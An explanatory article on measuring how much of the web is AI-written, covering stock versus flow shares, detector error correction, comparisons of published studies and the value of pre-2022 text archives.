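# The AI-written share of web text and the value of archives made before generative AI

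## What do "AI-written share" and "pre-2022 archive" mean?

The AI-written share of web text is the fraction of text on the public web that a language model generated or substantially edited. It was close to zero until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it has risen since. A pre-2022 archive is a dated collection of text from before that release, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, a newspaper's back issues or an old crawl of the web. The rise in AI-written text has made these archives more valuable, mainly because people almost certainly wrote nearly all of the text in them.

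AI developers care about this because new language models learn from web text, including text that earlier models wrote. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, in which developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, have it predict each next token, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Much of that text comes from the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) puts the amount at trillions of words from billions of pages.

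### Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine

Much of this text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and lets anyone download the results. Its crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows links to find more. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, gathered in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, but the pages themselves may be old, since a crawler can reach a page from 2009 for the first time in 2026.

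The crawler also cannot enter apps or pages behind a login, and some sites block it. Sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented too, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. A figure for "the web" in a study based on Common Crawl therefore covers only the part a crawler can reach, which leaves out most of the large social media platforms.

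The Internet Archive, another nonprofit, saves pages mainly so that people can look them up. Its Wayback Machine takes an address and a date and shows the page as it looked then. Swan reports in *Epochs of contamination* that the collection has passed a trillion pages. The saved copy is often the only one left. GZERO Media cites a Pew finding that nearly 40 percent of the web pages viewable in 2013 no longer exist.

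Researchers who want to know how much of the web is AI-written mostly sample the same Common Crawl files that developers train on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Each crawl has an index of all its pages, so researchers can draw a random sample and know each page's chance of selection. The crawls also go back years, so researchers can run a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, on pages from 2019 as well as 2026. Nearly every 2019 page it flags must be a false positive. Finally, developers pretrain on filtered versions of these files, so the AI-written share of a crawl is loosely related to the share in training data. Developers remove duplicates and junk and give some sources more weight, so if a quarter of a crawl's pages are AI-written, the proportion in the training set may be different.

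### Stock share and flow share

If a website has 900 pages written by people, and its owner adds 100 more in a year, 50 of them written by a language model, then 50 percent of the new pages and 5 percent of all the pages are AI-written. The 50 percent is the flow share, the AI-written fraction of pages newly published in a given period. The 5 percent is the stock share, the AI-written fraction of everything online at a given date.

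As long as the old pages contain no AI-written text, the two are linked by a product:

stock share = flow share × new pages as a fraction of all pages

Here that is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the owner keeps adding 100 pages a year, half of them written by a model, the stock share after *n* years is 50*n* / (900 + 100*n*). That is 5 percent after one year, 9 percent after two and 26 percent after ten, even though the flow share stays at 50 percent. Deleting old pages also raises the stock share. If the owner removes 400 of them at the end of the first year, it rises from 5 to 8 percent with no new AI-written pages. Using a model to rewrite an old page adds to the AI-written stock without adding to the count of new pages.

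Many of the conflicting headlines on this subject come from confusing the AI-written share of all pages with the share of new pages. In a Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 crawl. They found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of the pages, and on 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) led with the first figure and ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* led with the second, so someone who saw only the headlines could think the findings conflict.

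Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that AI produced about half of the new articles in a sample by the firm Graphite, which is a flow share. It also cites a 2022 Europol estimate that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026. "Online content" could mean the stock or the flow, so anyone checking the forecast must first choose one.

Even Pew's 35 percent is an unusual flow share. It pools nearly four years of publishing, so if AI use rose over that time, the share for the latest month is higher than the average. It covers only pages that were still online in July 2026. It is also based only on the 10 to 15 percent of pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew says are not a random subset of the web.

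### What counts as AI-written, and in what unit

A model can write a whole page from a one-line request, correct the grammar in a page someone drafted, or turn a person's rough notes into paragraphs. Researchers usually sort text into human-written, AI-edited and fully AI-generated, then decide which of these to count. Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model generated or revised its text. Bestvater and colleagues used a detector that scores pages from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or higher. A higher threshold would have given a lower share from the same pages.

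No natural threshold separates AI-written text from human-written text. One test collection that Visokay and colleagues used holds 258 English essays and scientific texts that people co-wrote with current language models. In the median text, the model had produced 77 percent of the tokens. Whether to call such a text AI-written depends on the purpose. A linguist counting word frequencies would want to leave it out, while a developer looking for accurate facts might want to keep it if the human author had checked them.

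The AI-written share depends as much on the unit counted as on what is labelled AI-written. Suppose that, after the imaginary site's first year, its human-written pages are 500 words each and the model's pages are 1,000. Only 200 of the site's 1,000 pages are articles, including 40 of the model's 50 pages. The rest are pages such as product listings and contact details.

| Unit counted | AI-written | Total | Share |
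|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Articles | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Words | 50,000 | 525,000 | 9.5% |
| Sites made up mostly of AI-written text | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Published studies differ in this way. Graphite counted articles. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), by He and colleagues, looks at whole websites dominated by machine-generated text. It cites a 2025 study by the company Ahrefs titled "74% of New Webpages Include AI Content". Going by the title, a page counts even if people wrote most of it. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which 58 percent of Common Crawl's captures have. Their figure therefore leaves out single comments, short reviews and most individual posts.

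Tokens are the natural unit for training, because a model learns from each token, not each page. For readers, it makes more sense to weight pages by how often people see them. Visokay and colleagues approximate this with PageRank, which measures how much time someone following links at random would spend on each domain. Across their crawls, the most heavily linked tier of domains holds 4.2 percent of the pages and 30.2 percent of this estimated exposure. If AI-written text is concentrated on obscure sites, a count of pages will overstate how much of it people read.

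### What a date can establish

A "pre-2022" archive can include text from 2022, because the usual cut-off is ChatGPT's release at the end of November that year. Visokay and colleagues, however, treat only crawls from before January 2022 as practically free of AI-written text, because they date the arrival of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, to that month.

Some machine-written text on the web is older than either date. A little of it came from the earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rajiv Pant, a former technology chief at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, notes in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) that the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015. An article from 2025 may also involve no automation. Pant considers an article's date useful context but not proof of who or what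 wrote it.

A pre-2022 date is much stronger evidence of human authorship for a collection of millions of pages than for a single article, because so little machine-written text was in circulation then that nearly everything in the collection must be human work. The best evidence of a page's age is its capture date, the day an archive saved it. A site owner can later change the date printed on the page, but cannot alter the copy in someone else's archive.

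### The comparison with low-background steel

People who write about old archives often compare them to scrap steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmakers blow air, or oxygen taken from the air, through molten iron. After the explosions, that air carried traces of radioactive fallout, and some of it ended up in the steel. An instrument that detects very faint radiation works badly inside a radioactive casing, so laboratories looked for older steel, much of which came from old ships. Pant gives the example of the battleship USS *Indiana*. Steel from its hull went into a shielded room in Richland, Washington, where specialists measure radioactivity inside the human body.

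The artist and programmer Kyle McDonald applied the idea to training data on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. Its best-known promoter is John Graham-Cumming, a software engineer who later joined the board of the internet company Cloudflare. In March 2023 he set up lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a catalogue that points to collections of text, images and video made before AI-generated material became common. He wrote on the forum Hacker News that its aim was "to keep track of stuff that we know humans made."

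Palmer, in *We used to hoard pre-nuclear steel*, names several of the entries:

- a full copy of Wikipedia from August 2022
- Project Gutenberg's library of public-domain books
- the photo archives of the Library of Congress
- the Arctic Code Vault, a store of software code that the hosting service GitHub created in 2020
- wordfreq, a software library with data on how often words occur in many languages

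The last of these fits the comparison best. Robyn Speer developed the wordfreq library to measure human language. She ended the project in September 2024 because so much of the web had become model output, which contaminated the text the library measured.

The two cases also differ. Demand for old steel faded because fallout declined after the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. By 2008, the radiation dose that fallout added to the natural background was less than a twentieth of its peak. AI-written text, however, stays online until someone deletes it, and new pages keep adding more. Old text could still lose its extra value if developers learned to train safely on AI-written text or found a cheap way to certify new human writing. Certified new writing would be the counterpart of the new low-background steel that, as Pant mentions,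 went into the PandaX-II detector.

Text also costs almost nothing to copy. A steel plate can line only one room, but every AI company in the world can train on the same copy of Wikipedia. Even the steel was never as rare as commonly believed. Swan attributes its price to the difficulty of salvage and notes that one battleship would make a great many Geiger counters. When old text is scarce, the reason is usually legal or commercial. A publisher may keep its back issues behind a paywall or hold rights that cover preservation but not model training.

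Text also goes out of date. A steel plate from 1920 can still shield a new detector, but an archive from 2021 contains nothing about later events, laws or software. One commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that pre-AI content can only become more precious, since nobody can make more of it. That is true of old text but not of human writing in general, which people still produce every day. New human writing is now mixed in with everything else, though, and no instrument can check a paragraph the way a radiation counter checks a steel plate.

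### What decides the value of an old archive

The value of a pre-2022 archive to an AI developer depends on four questions, and a reassuring answer to any of them lowers that value. The first is how much of the new text on the web is AI-written. If this flow share were small, developers could go on collecting text as before. The second is whether AI-written text harms the models that train on it. Researchers have warned of model collapse, a loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier ones, but if developers can easily avoid the harm, text from 2021 has no special advantage over text from 2026. The third is whether anyone can identify human text reliably and at scale. If so, this year's human writing can replace the old archive and is more up to date. The fourth is who may use the old text. An archive that anyone can download may be very useful to the whole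 field without giving any company an edge over another, while a collection under exclusive licence could give its licensee one.

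## How can AI-written text be measured across millions of pages?

Researchers measure the AI-written share by running a detector over a sample of pages and counting how many it flags. The raw count can be too high or too low, because detectors flag some human-written pages and miss some AI-written ones. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, and the sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Researchers who know both rates can calculate the true share from the flagged share. But the rates are hard to determine for ordinary web pages, which are much messier than the passages in most tests.

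### Trained classifiers

Some detectors, such as the commercial detector Pangram, learn from labelled examples. Their developers collect texts that people wrote, have language models write or edit matching ones, and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the groups. In *EditLens*, Thai and colleagues (2025) trained a related network to score how heavily a language model had changed a text. Pangram released a version that anyone can run, known as open Pangram, which Pew used for the figures in the previous section. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated.

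In the same study, "notably" appears 27.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "additionally" 6.1 times as often. Neither word proves anything alone, but a neural network classifier can combine many such clues, though it can also learn misleading ones. Open Pangram's false positives cluster on particular websites, which suggests that it sometimes reacts to a site's template rather than the writing.

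### Perplexity methods

Other detectors need no examples of AI-written text. They rely on the tendency of language models to pick likely words. A model reading a text assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a detector can look up the probability *P* of the token that actually came next. Averaging over all *L* tokens gives the log-perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model:

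log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × the sum of log *P* over all tokens

Text written by a language model usually has low perplexity, but an unusual prompt can raise it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer used "capybara" alongside "black holes", and its perplexity was well above the average for human writing.

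Their detector, Binoculars, handles this with a second, closely related model. At each point in the text, it works out how surprising one model's predictions for the next token would be to the other. The average is the log-cross-perplexity. It is high when the subject makes the next word hard to guess, whoever is writing. Binoculars then divides one by the other:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

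People's word choices tend to be harder for a language model to predict than another model's, so human text gets a higher score. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it machine-written. In tests on several kinds of writing, Binoculars detected over 90 percent of ChatGPT's output while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of human-written text.

Those results are from 2024, and the method largely fails to detect text from newer models. In 2026, *DeGenTWeb* tested it on websites written by recent models. For five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the median page scored between 0.94 and 0.98, which is in the human range. Binoculars also tends to flag famous human texts that the models memorised in training. Its scores led *DeGenTWeb* to misclassify some sites, including one that hosts the Bible.

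### Error rates on test passages

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, published before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the AI passages. For some, the model got a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For others, it read five passages by one of the human writers and imitated the style.

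| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing only | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Most AI-written web pages probably resemble plainly prompted text more than imitations of a particular author, which few site owners have reason to produce. The scientific results are more worrying for anyone measuring AI use in research papers, because Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Part of this comes from a strict scoring rule that counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would cut Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10 to 6 percent.

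Finding no false positives in 495 passages also doesn't rule out a small error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human texts would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 495. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) likewise found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero, but on only 200 human and 200 AI-generated texts.

In a larger audit from the University of Chicago, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news and product reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram flagged at most 0.75 percent of the human texts in any genre and missed at most 2 percent of the AI-generated texts by any model in any genre. GPTZero's highest error rates were 2.4 and 7 percent. These rates are slightly too low because Jabarian and Imas chose each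 detector's best threshold using the same passages. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37 percent of the text by Claude Opus 4.

An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of GPT-2, did far worse, flagging 31 to 78 percent of the human texts as AI-written, depending on the genre. When StealthGPT rewrote the AI passages to disguise them, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

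### From the flagged share to the true share

If a fraction *p* of pages is AI-written, a detector's flags come partly from those pages and partly from the human-written remainder. The flagged share *q* is therefore:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × FPR

where FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

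*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

The share of pages a detector flags can be higher or lower than the true AI-written share, depending on the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.725 flags 10 percent of pages. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or 12.6 percent. If the rate is 4.5 percent, the true share is (0.10 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 8.1 percent.

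The false-positive rate matters most when AI-written text is rare. If the detector flagged 40 percent of pages, the two false-positive rates would give estimates of 54.5 and 52.2 percent, which are proportionally much closer than when few pages are flagged. An error in the sensitivity has the same proportional effect however many pages are flagged. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, raising the assumed sensitivity from 0.725 to 0.9 cuts the estimate by about a fifth, whether the detector flags 10 percent of pages or 40 percent.

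A detector can accurately estimate the AI-written share of a large collection and still be unreliable on a single text. In the example with a 4.5 percent false-positive rate, about four in ten of the flagged pages are human-written, yet the estimated share of 8.1 percent is correct. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) strongly discourages schools from treating Pangram's verdict as the only evidence of plagiarism. Verdicts on single texts can still have consequences. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

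### Why pages from before 2022 make a good control

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and rates measured on test passages may not hold on the web. Visokay and colleagues set open Pangram's English threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark. On English-only pages from crawls made before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was AI-written, it flagged 4.5 percent. On pages where Common Crawl had detected both English and another language, it flagged 28.5 percent.

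Old crawls are a better guide than a benchmark because they contain the same mixture of shop pages, local news and badly extracted text as the crawls that researchers want to measure. They are also large enough to show how the errors vary. These are the shares of pre-2022 pages that each detector flagged:

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
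| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

A single correction for the whole web would distort comparisons between these groups. If open Pangram flagged 10 percent of pages on both .com and .edu sites, and its sensitivity were 0.725 on each, the true shares would be about 7 percent for .com and 11 percent for .edu.

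Some of the flagged pages could in principle be early machine-written text. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, the company's paid detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged. The flags on old pages are therefore almost certainly mistakes. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* estimates about one false positive in 10,000, which fits this result. The paid detector looks far more accurate than the open one, but Pangram charges for it by the word, so running it on millions of pages would be very expensive.

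### The model of Visokay and colleagues

Visokay and colleagues combined these ideas into one estimate for each of 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They first sorted the domains in each crawl into six strata by PageRank, which measures how central a domain is in the web's network of links. A simple random sample would include very few of the most central domains, so they took all of the roughly 900 in the top stratum and random samples from the other five. They then drew random pages from each chosen domain, for a total of about 72,000 pages per crawl and 5.1 million across all crawls.

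Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those containing English. A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. On human-written, English-only pages, open Pangram wrongly flags 4.5 percent and Binoculars 3 percent. If these errors are independent, both detectors will flag only about one in 740 human-written pages, so a double flag is strong evidence of AI. The old crawls supported this assumption, since both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million pages, close to the 5,422 expected if the errors were independent.

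Binoculars added little, so the results depend mostly on open Pangram. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. By the fitted model's estimate, it was also barely better than chance at separating AI-written pages from human ones.

To measure how much AI-written text a detector misses, which the old crawls cannot show, Visokay and colleagues used text known to be AI-written from three benchmark collections. Excluding texts that resembled open Pangram's training data lowered its measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English from 0.899 to 0.725. For other languages they had one collection, and open Pangram caught 36.3 percent of the AI-generated text in it. Pangram 4 caught 70.8 percent of the same texts, so much of what the open version missed was detectable.

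A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the AI-written share together. It split pages into groups by language, length, PageRank stratum and domain ending. Each group had its own false-positive rate, while sensitivity differed only between English and non-English pages. Estimates for groups with few pages drew on the results for similar groups. The model was Bayesian, so it gave a range of plausible values for every quantity, and uncertainty about the error rates widened the range for the AI-written share.

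The last step was to reweight the groups to match their shares of pages in the whole crawl. Suppose half of a sample comes from central sites, where 10 percent of pages are AI-written, and half from obscure sites, where 30 percent are. The sample average is 20 percent. If central sites hold a tenth of all pages, the correct figure is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30, or 28 percent.

### What could bias the estimate

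Two features of the method push the estimate down. The model counts the small amount of machine text in the old crawls as false positives, so it corrects for slightly too many of them. It also treats the detectors' misses as independent, although each detector is more likely to miss a text that the other misses. When neither detector flags a page, the model therefore overestimates the probability that a person wrote it.

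The estimate for non-English pages could be too high or too low. More than half of those in the sample are in languages that none of the test collections cover, and the AI-generated test texts came from 2023 models. If open Pangram detects more than 36.3 percent of AI-written text in these languages, a correction using that figure is too large. The statistical model allows for some of this by letting sensitivity change after 2021, and it revised the non-English figure upward. But text from newer AI models may be harder to detect, which would make the correction too small.

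The biggest uncertainty is whether open Pangram's false-positive rate has changed since 2021. The share of flagged pages may rise because there is more AI-written text or because the detector is flagging more human text, perhaps because site templates changed or people began to write more like chatbots. The main model allows each detector's error rates to shift once, after the last old crawl, and estimates the AI-written share in August 2026 at 23.6 percent. A version with no shift gives 27.7 percent but fits the data much worse. In a smaller trial, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent.

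The published 95 percent range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent is much too narrow to reflect the overall uncertainty because it is based on assuming the single shift. It also doesn't account for similarities among pages on the same site, which probably makes it even narrower. A sample of recent pages known to be written by people would help settle the matter, but it is hard to collect.

### Judging whole sites

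DeGenTWeb reduces detector errors by classifying whole websites instead of individual pages. It counts a site only if nearly all its informative text is machine-generated, so a site whose human-written text was polished by a model should not qualify. The system extracts the main text from each page and drops pages that are short, repetitive or mostly copied from elsewhere on the site. It needs 15 pages that pass these filters, and the detector Binoculars scores each one. A simple classifier then labels the site based on the spread of the scores.

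The researchers tested this on sites from a 2014 crawl and on copies in which language models had rewritten the body of every page. With one page per site, the system missed 15.2 percent of the machine-written sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of the human-written sites. More pages help because a detector that is usually right about a site's pages can misjudge a few and still be right about most of them.

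That logic fails when the detector is wrong about nearly every page. In September 2026 the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool, and DeGenTWeb then flagged none of the 67 new sites the researchers made with it. Replacing Binoculars with Pangram's paid detector let the system identify all 67, but classifying 100,000 sites would then cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers kept Binoculars for their survey and describe the results as lower bounds.

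Many sites also have too little text to judge. The researchers sampled about 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl, but only 117,069 had 15 usable pages. The results therefore describe only sites with a fair amount of English prose.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate the AI-written share of a collection without classifying each text. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Weixin Liang and others, who used changes in how often words appeared to infer how much of the text in scientific papers had been modified by language models.

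The arithmetic is the same as in the detector correction. Suppose people use "notably" 10 times per million words. At 27.1 times that rate, AI-edited text would contain it 271 times per million. If a new collection contains it 36.1 times per million, the AI-edited share is (36.1 − 10) / (271 − 10), or 10 percent. A real estimate combines many words, so a change in how often people use one of them has less effect.

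Counting words this way takes little computation and works well for large collections of similar documents, such as abstracts in one field. It is less reliable when human vocabulary changes too. If people had picked up "notably" from chatbots and now used it 20 times per million words, the same count would imply an AI-written share of only 6.4 percent. Web text is even harder to measure, because a change in the mix of subjects also changes the mix of words.

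### What the crawl leaves out

These corrections cannot make up for pages that never entered the sample. Nobody can tell from a crawl whether the text behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block the crawler is more or less AI-written than the rest. Other pages are in the crawl but nearly empty, because many sites use scripts to load their text in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not open pages in a browser, so it saves little of that text.

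Very short texts are missing from these measurements because detectors handle them badly. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words, and in the Chicago audit GPTZero missed 12 percent of Claude Opus 4's product reviews under 50 words, compared with 5 percent of all the model's product reviews. Visokay and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 500 characters, or about 80 English words. A long comment thread can meet that minimum, but the detector scores it as one document, so a page with 40 human comments and 10 chatbot comments gets a single result.

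## How much of the web is written with AI now?

By mid-2026, between a tenth and a quarter of the pages a web crawler can reach contained AI-written text. Among newly published pages, the share was between a third and a half. Both ranges are wide mainly because the studies behind them count different things.

Six studies have tried to measure the AI-written share of the web as a whole: three by academic teams, one by the Pew Research Center, and two by marketing firms.

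### All pages, old and new

Visokay and colleagues ran the largest study, which covered 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 crawls. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 23.6 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply that the share more than doubled in nineteen months, from about 11 percent in January 2025.

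They also refitted their model under other assumptions. The figure stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent as long as the detectors' error rates shifted only once after 2021 and the AI-written share could change over time. If open Pangram's false-positive rate has instead kept rising, the estimates of the AI-written share and of the acceleration in its growth are both too high.

Pew used a simpler design. Bestvater and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran open Pangram on all 490,000. They reported the share it flagged as AI-written, without correcting for detection errors. That share was about 1 percent before ChatGPT's release and 10 percent in July 2026.

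The Pew team then ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial version. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of pages, but high agreement is expected because most pages are human-written and any two decent detectors would agree on those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The overall shares of AI-written pages were close, partly because the team had chosen its cut-off score of 0.2 to match the commercial detector's results.

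### Newly published pages

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 addresses that the archive had first saved that month, with at most one from any site. They took the earliest saved copy of each page and kept its longest paragraph if that was in English and had at least 100 words. The share of these paragraphs that a commercial version of Pangram classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from roughly zero before ChatGPT to about 35 percent by the first half of 2025.

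The paper charts how much of that 35 percent is fully AI-generated but doesn't give the number in the text. A news summary, *AI Now Powers Over a Third of New Websites, Landmark Study Reveals*, puts it at 17.6 percent, which would be about half of the 35 percent. That figure is secondhand and needs confirmation.

The date an archive first saves a page also only approximates its publication date, so some old pages count as new, which makes the measured AI-written share of new pages lower than the true share.

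*DeGenTWeb*, which looks for whole websites dominated by machine-generated text, uses a similar stand-in, estimating when each site began from the earliest capture date among its sampled pages. Its abstract gives 20.9 percent as the share of machine-dominated sites among those that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026. Because the analysis groups sites by their earliest capture date, this figure is closer to a flow share for new sites than to a stock share. Over the whole sample of 117,069 sites, from 2020 to 2026, the share was 7.3 percent.

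Among sites grouped by date of first capture, the AI-written share rose from 2.0 percent in the second half of 2022 to 25.0 percent in the first half of 2025, and then fell. The fall may not be real, because Binoculars, the detector used for these figures, misses most text from the newest models, and the 2026 group contains only 2,839 sites.

A count of sites also leaves out most of those that began using AI some time after they launched. The researchers found 34,172 sites with at least four dated pages from before ChatGPT's release and at least four from after it. On 4,774 of them, or 14 percent, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like than the earlier ones. When they shuffled the dates at random, an average of 334 sites met the same test, so chance explains very little of the change. One of the 4,774, a site about employee benefits, kept the same author name and topics, but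 its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

The best-known figure, that AI now writes half of new articles, comes from the marketing agency Graphite. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* used a sample of 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and published between January 2020 and March 2026. Three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) classified every article, and Graphite averaged the results. With Pangram and Copyleaks, an article counted as AI-generated if the detector attributed most of its text to AI. With GPTZero, it counted if the verdict was "AI" or "Mixed".

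The AI-generated share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years. Then it levelled off, at 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 percent a year later.

As a marketing firm, Graphite has a commercial interest in this subject, but it did test its detectors. They flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of the 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written. Graphite also had three recent models write 6,000 articles, and each detector missed less than 2 percent of them on average. It didn't test articles that a model drafted and a person then rewrote, which are probably harder to detect.

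An earlier Graphite study used a single detector, Surfer, and its figures were 3.3 percentage points higher on average than the later study's. According to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*, the earlier study put the AI share at 5 percent even before ChatGPT. Nearly all of that 5 percent must have been flagged by mistake, so the later figures are probably lower in part because there were fewer false positives.

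The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software. For *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 English pages, each from a different domain, that its crawler had first found in April 2025. The detector labelled 2.5 percent of the pages as purely AI, 71.7 percent as a mixture and 25.8 percent as purely human. The 74 percent in the title is the sum of the first two groups.

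This is the weakest of the six studies. Law gives no error rates for the detector and no results for pages from before ChatGPT, so readers can't tell how many of the pages labeled as mixed were written without AI. Ahrefs was also about to launch the detector as a product.

### Comparing like with like

| Study | Stock or flow | Unit | What counts as AI-written | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
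| Visokay and colleagues | Stock | Pages with 500 or more characters, all languages | Generated or edited | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock | The same, English-only | Generated or edited | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock | English pages | Generated or substantially edited | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Flow, pooled over nearly four years | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | July 2026 | 35% |
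| *DeGenTWeb* | Roughly flow | English websites, by first capture | Nearly all of the site's prose generated | First half of 2025 | 25.0% |
| *DeGenTWeb* | Roughly flow | English websites, by first capture | Nearly all of the site's prose generated | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow | English pages, one per site | Generated or assisted | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
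| Graphite | Flow | English articles | Mostly generated | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |
| Law | Flow | English pages, one per domain | Any AI text | April 2025 | 74.2% |
| Law | Flow | English pages, one per domain | Nothing but AI text | April 2025 | 2.5% |

The flow figures range from 2.5 to 74.2 percent, mostly because they use different definitions. Law also sorts the mixed pages by how much of their text is AI-written, but it is unclear whether the percentages are shares of the mixed pages or of all pages. Pages that are more than 40 percent AI-written make up 28 percent of the sample if the percentages are shares of the mixed pages, and 39 percent if they are shares of all pages. Both figures are close to the 35 percent that Dolezal and colleagues found at about the same time.

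The gap between that 35 percent and Graphite's 50 percent has two likely causes. Graphite counts only articles, which AI can produce more easily than many other kinds of page. Sites that publish more articles also count for more in Graphite's figure, while the Internet Archive sample takes at most one page per site each month. Sites that rely on AI publish a lot. *DeGenTWeb* describes 18 AI-written sites that collect advertising money through one account and hold more than 290,000 posts between them. These sites can supply at most 18 pages to a month's Internet Archive sample, but any of their posts could appear in a sample of articles.

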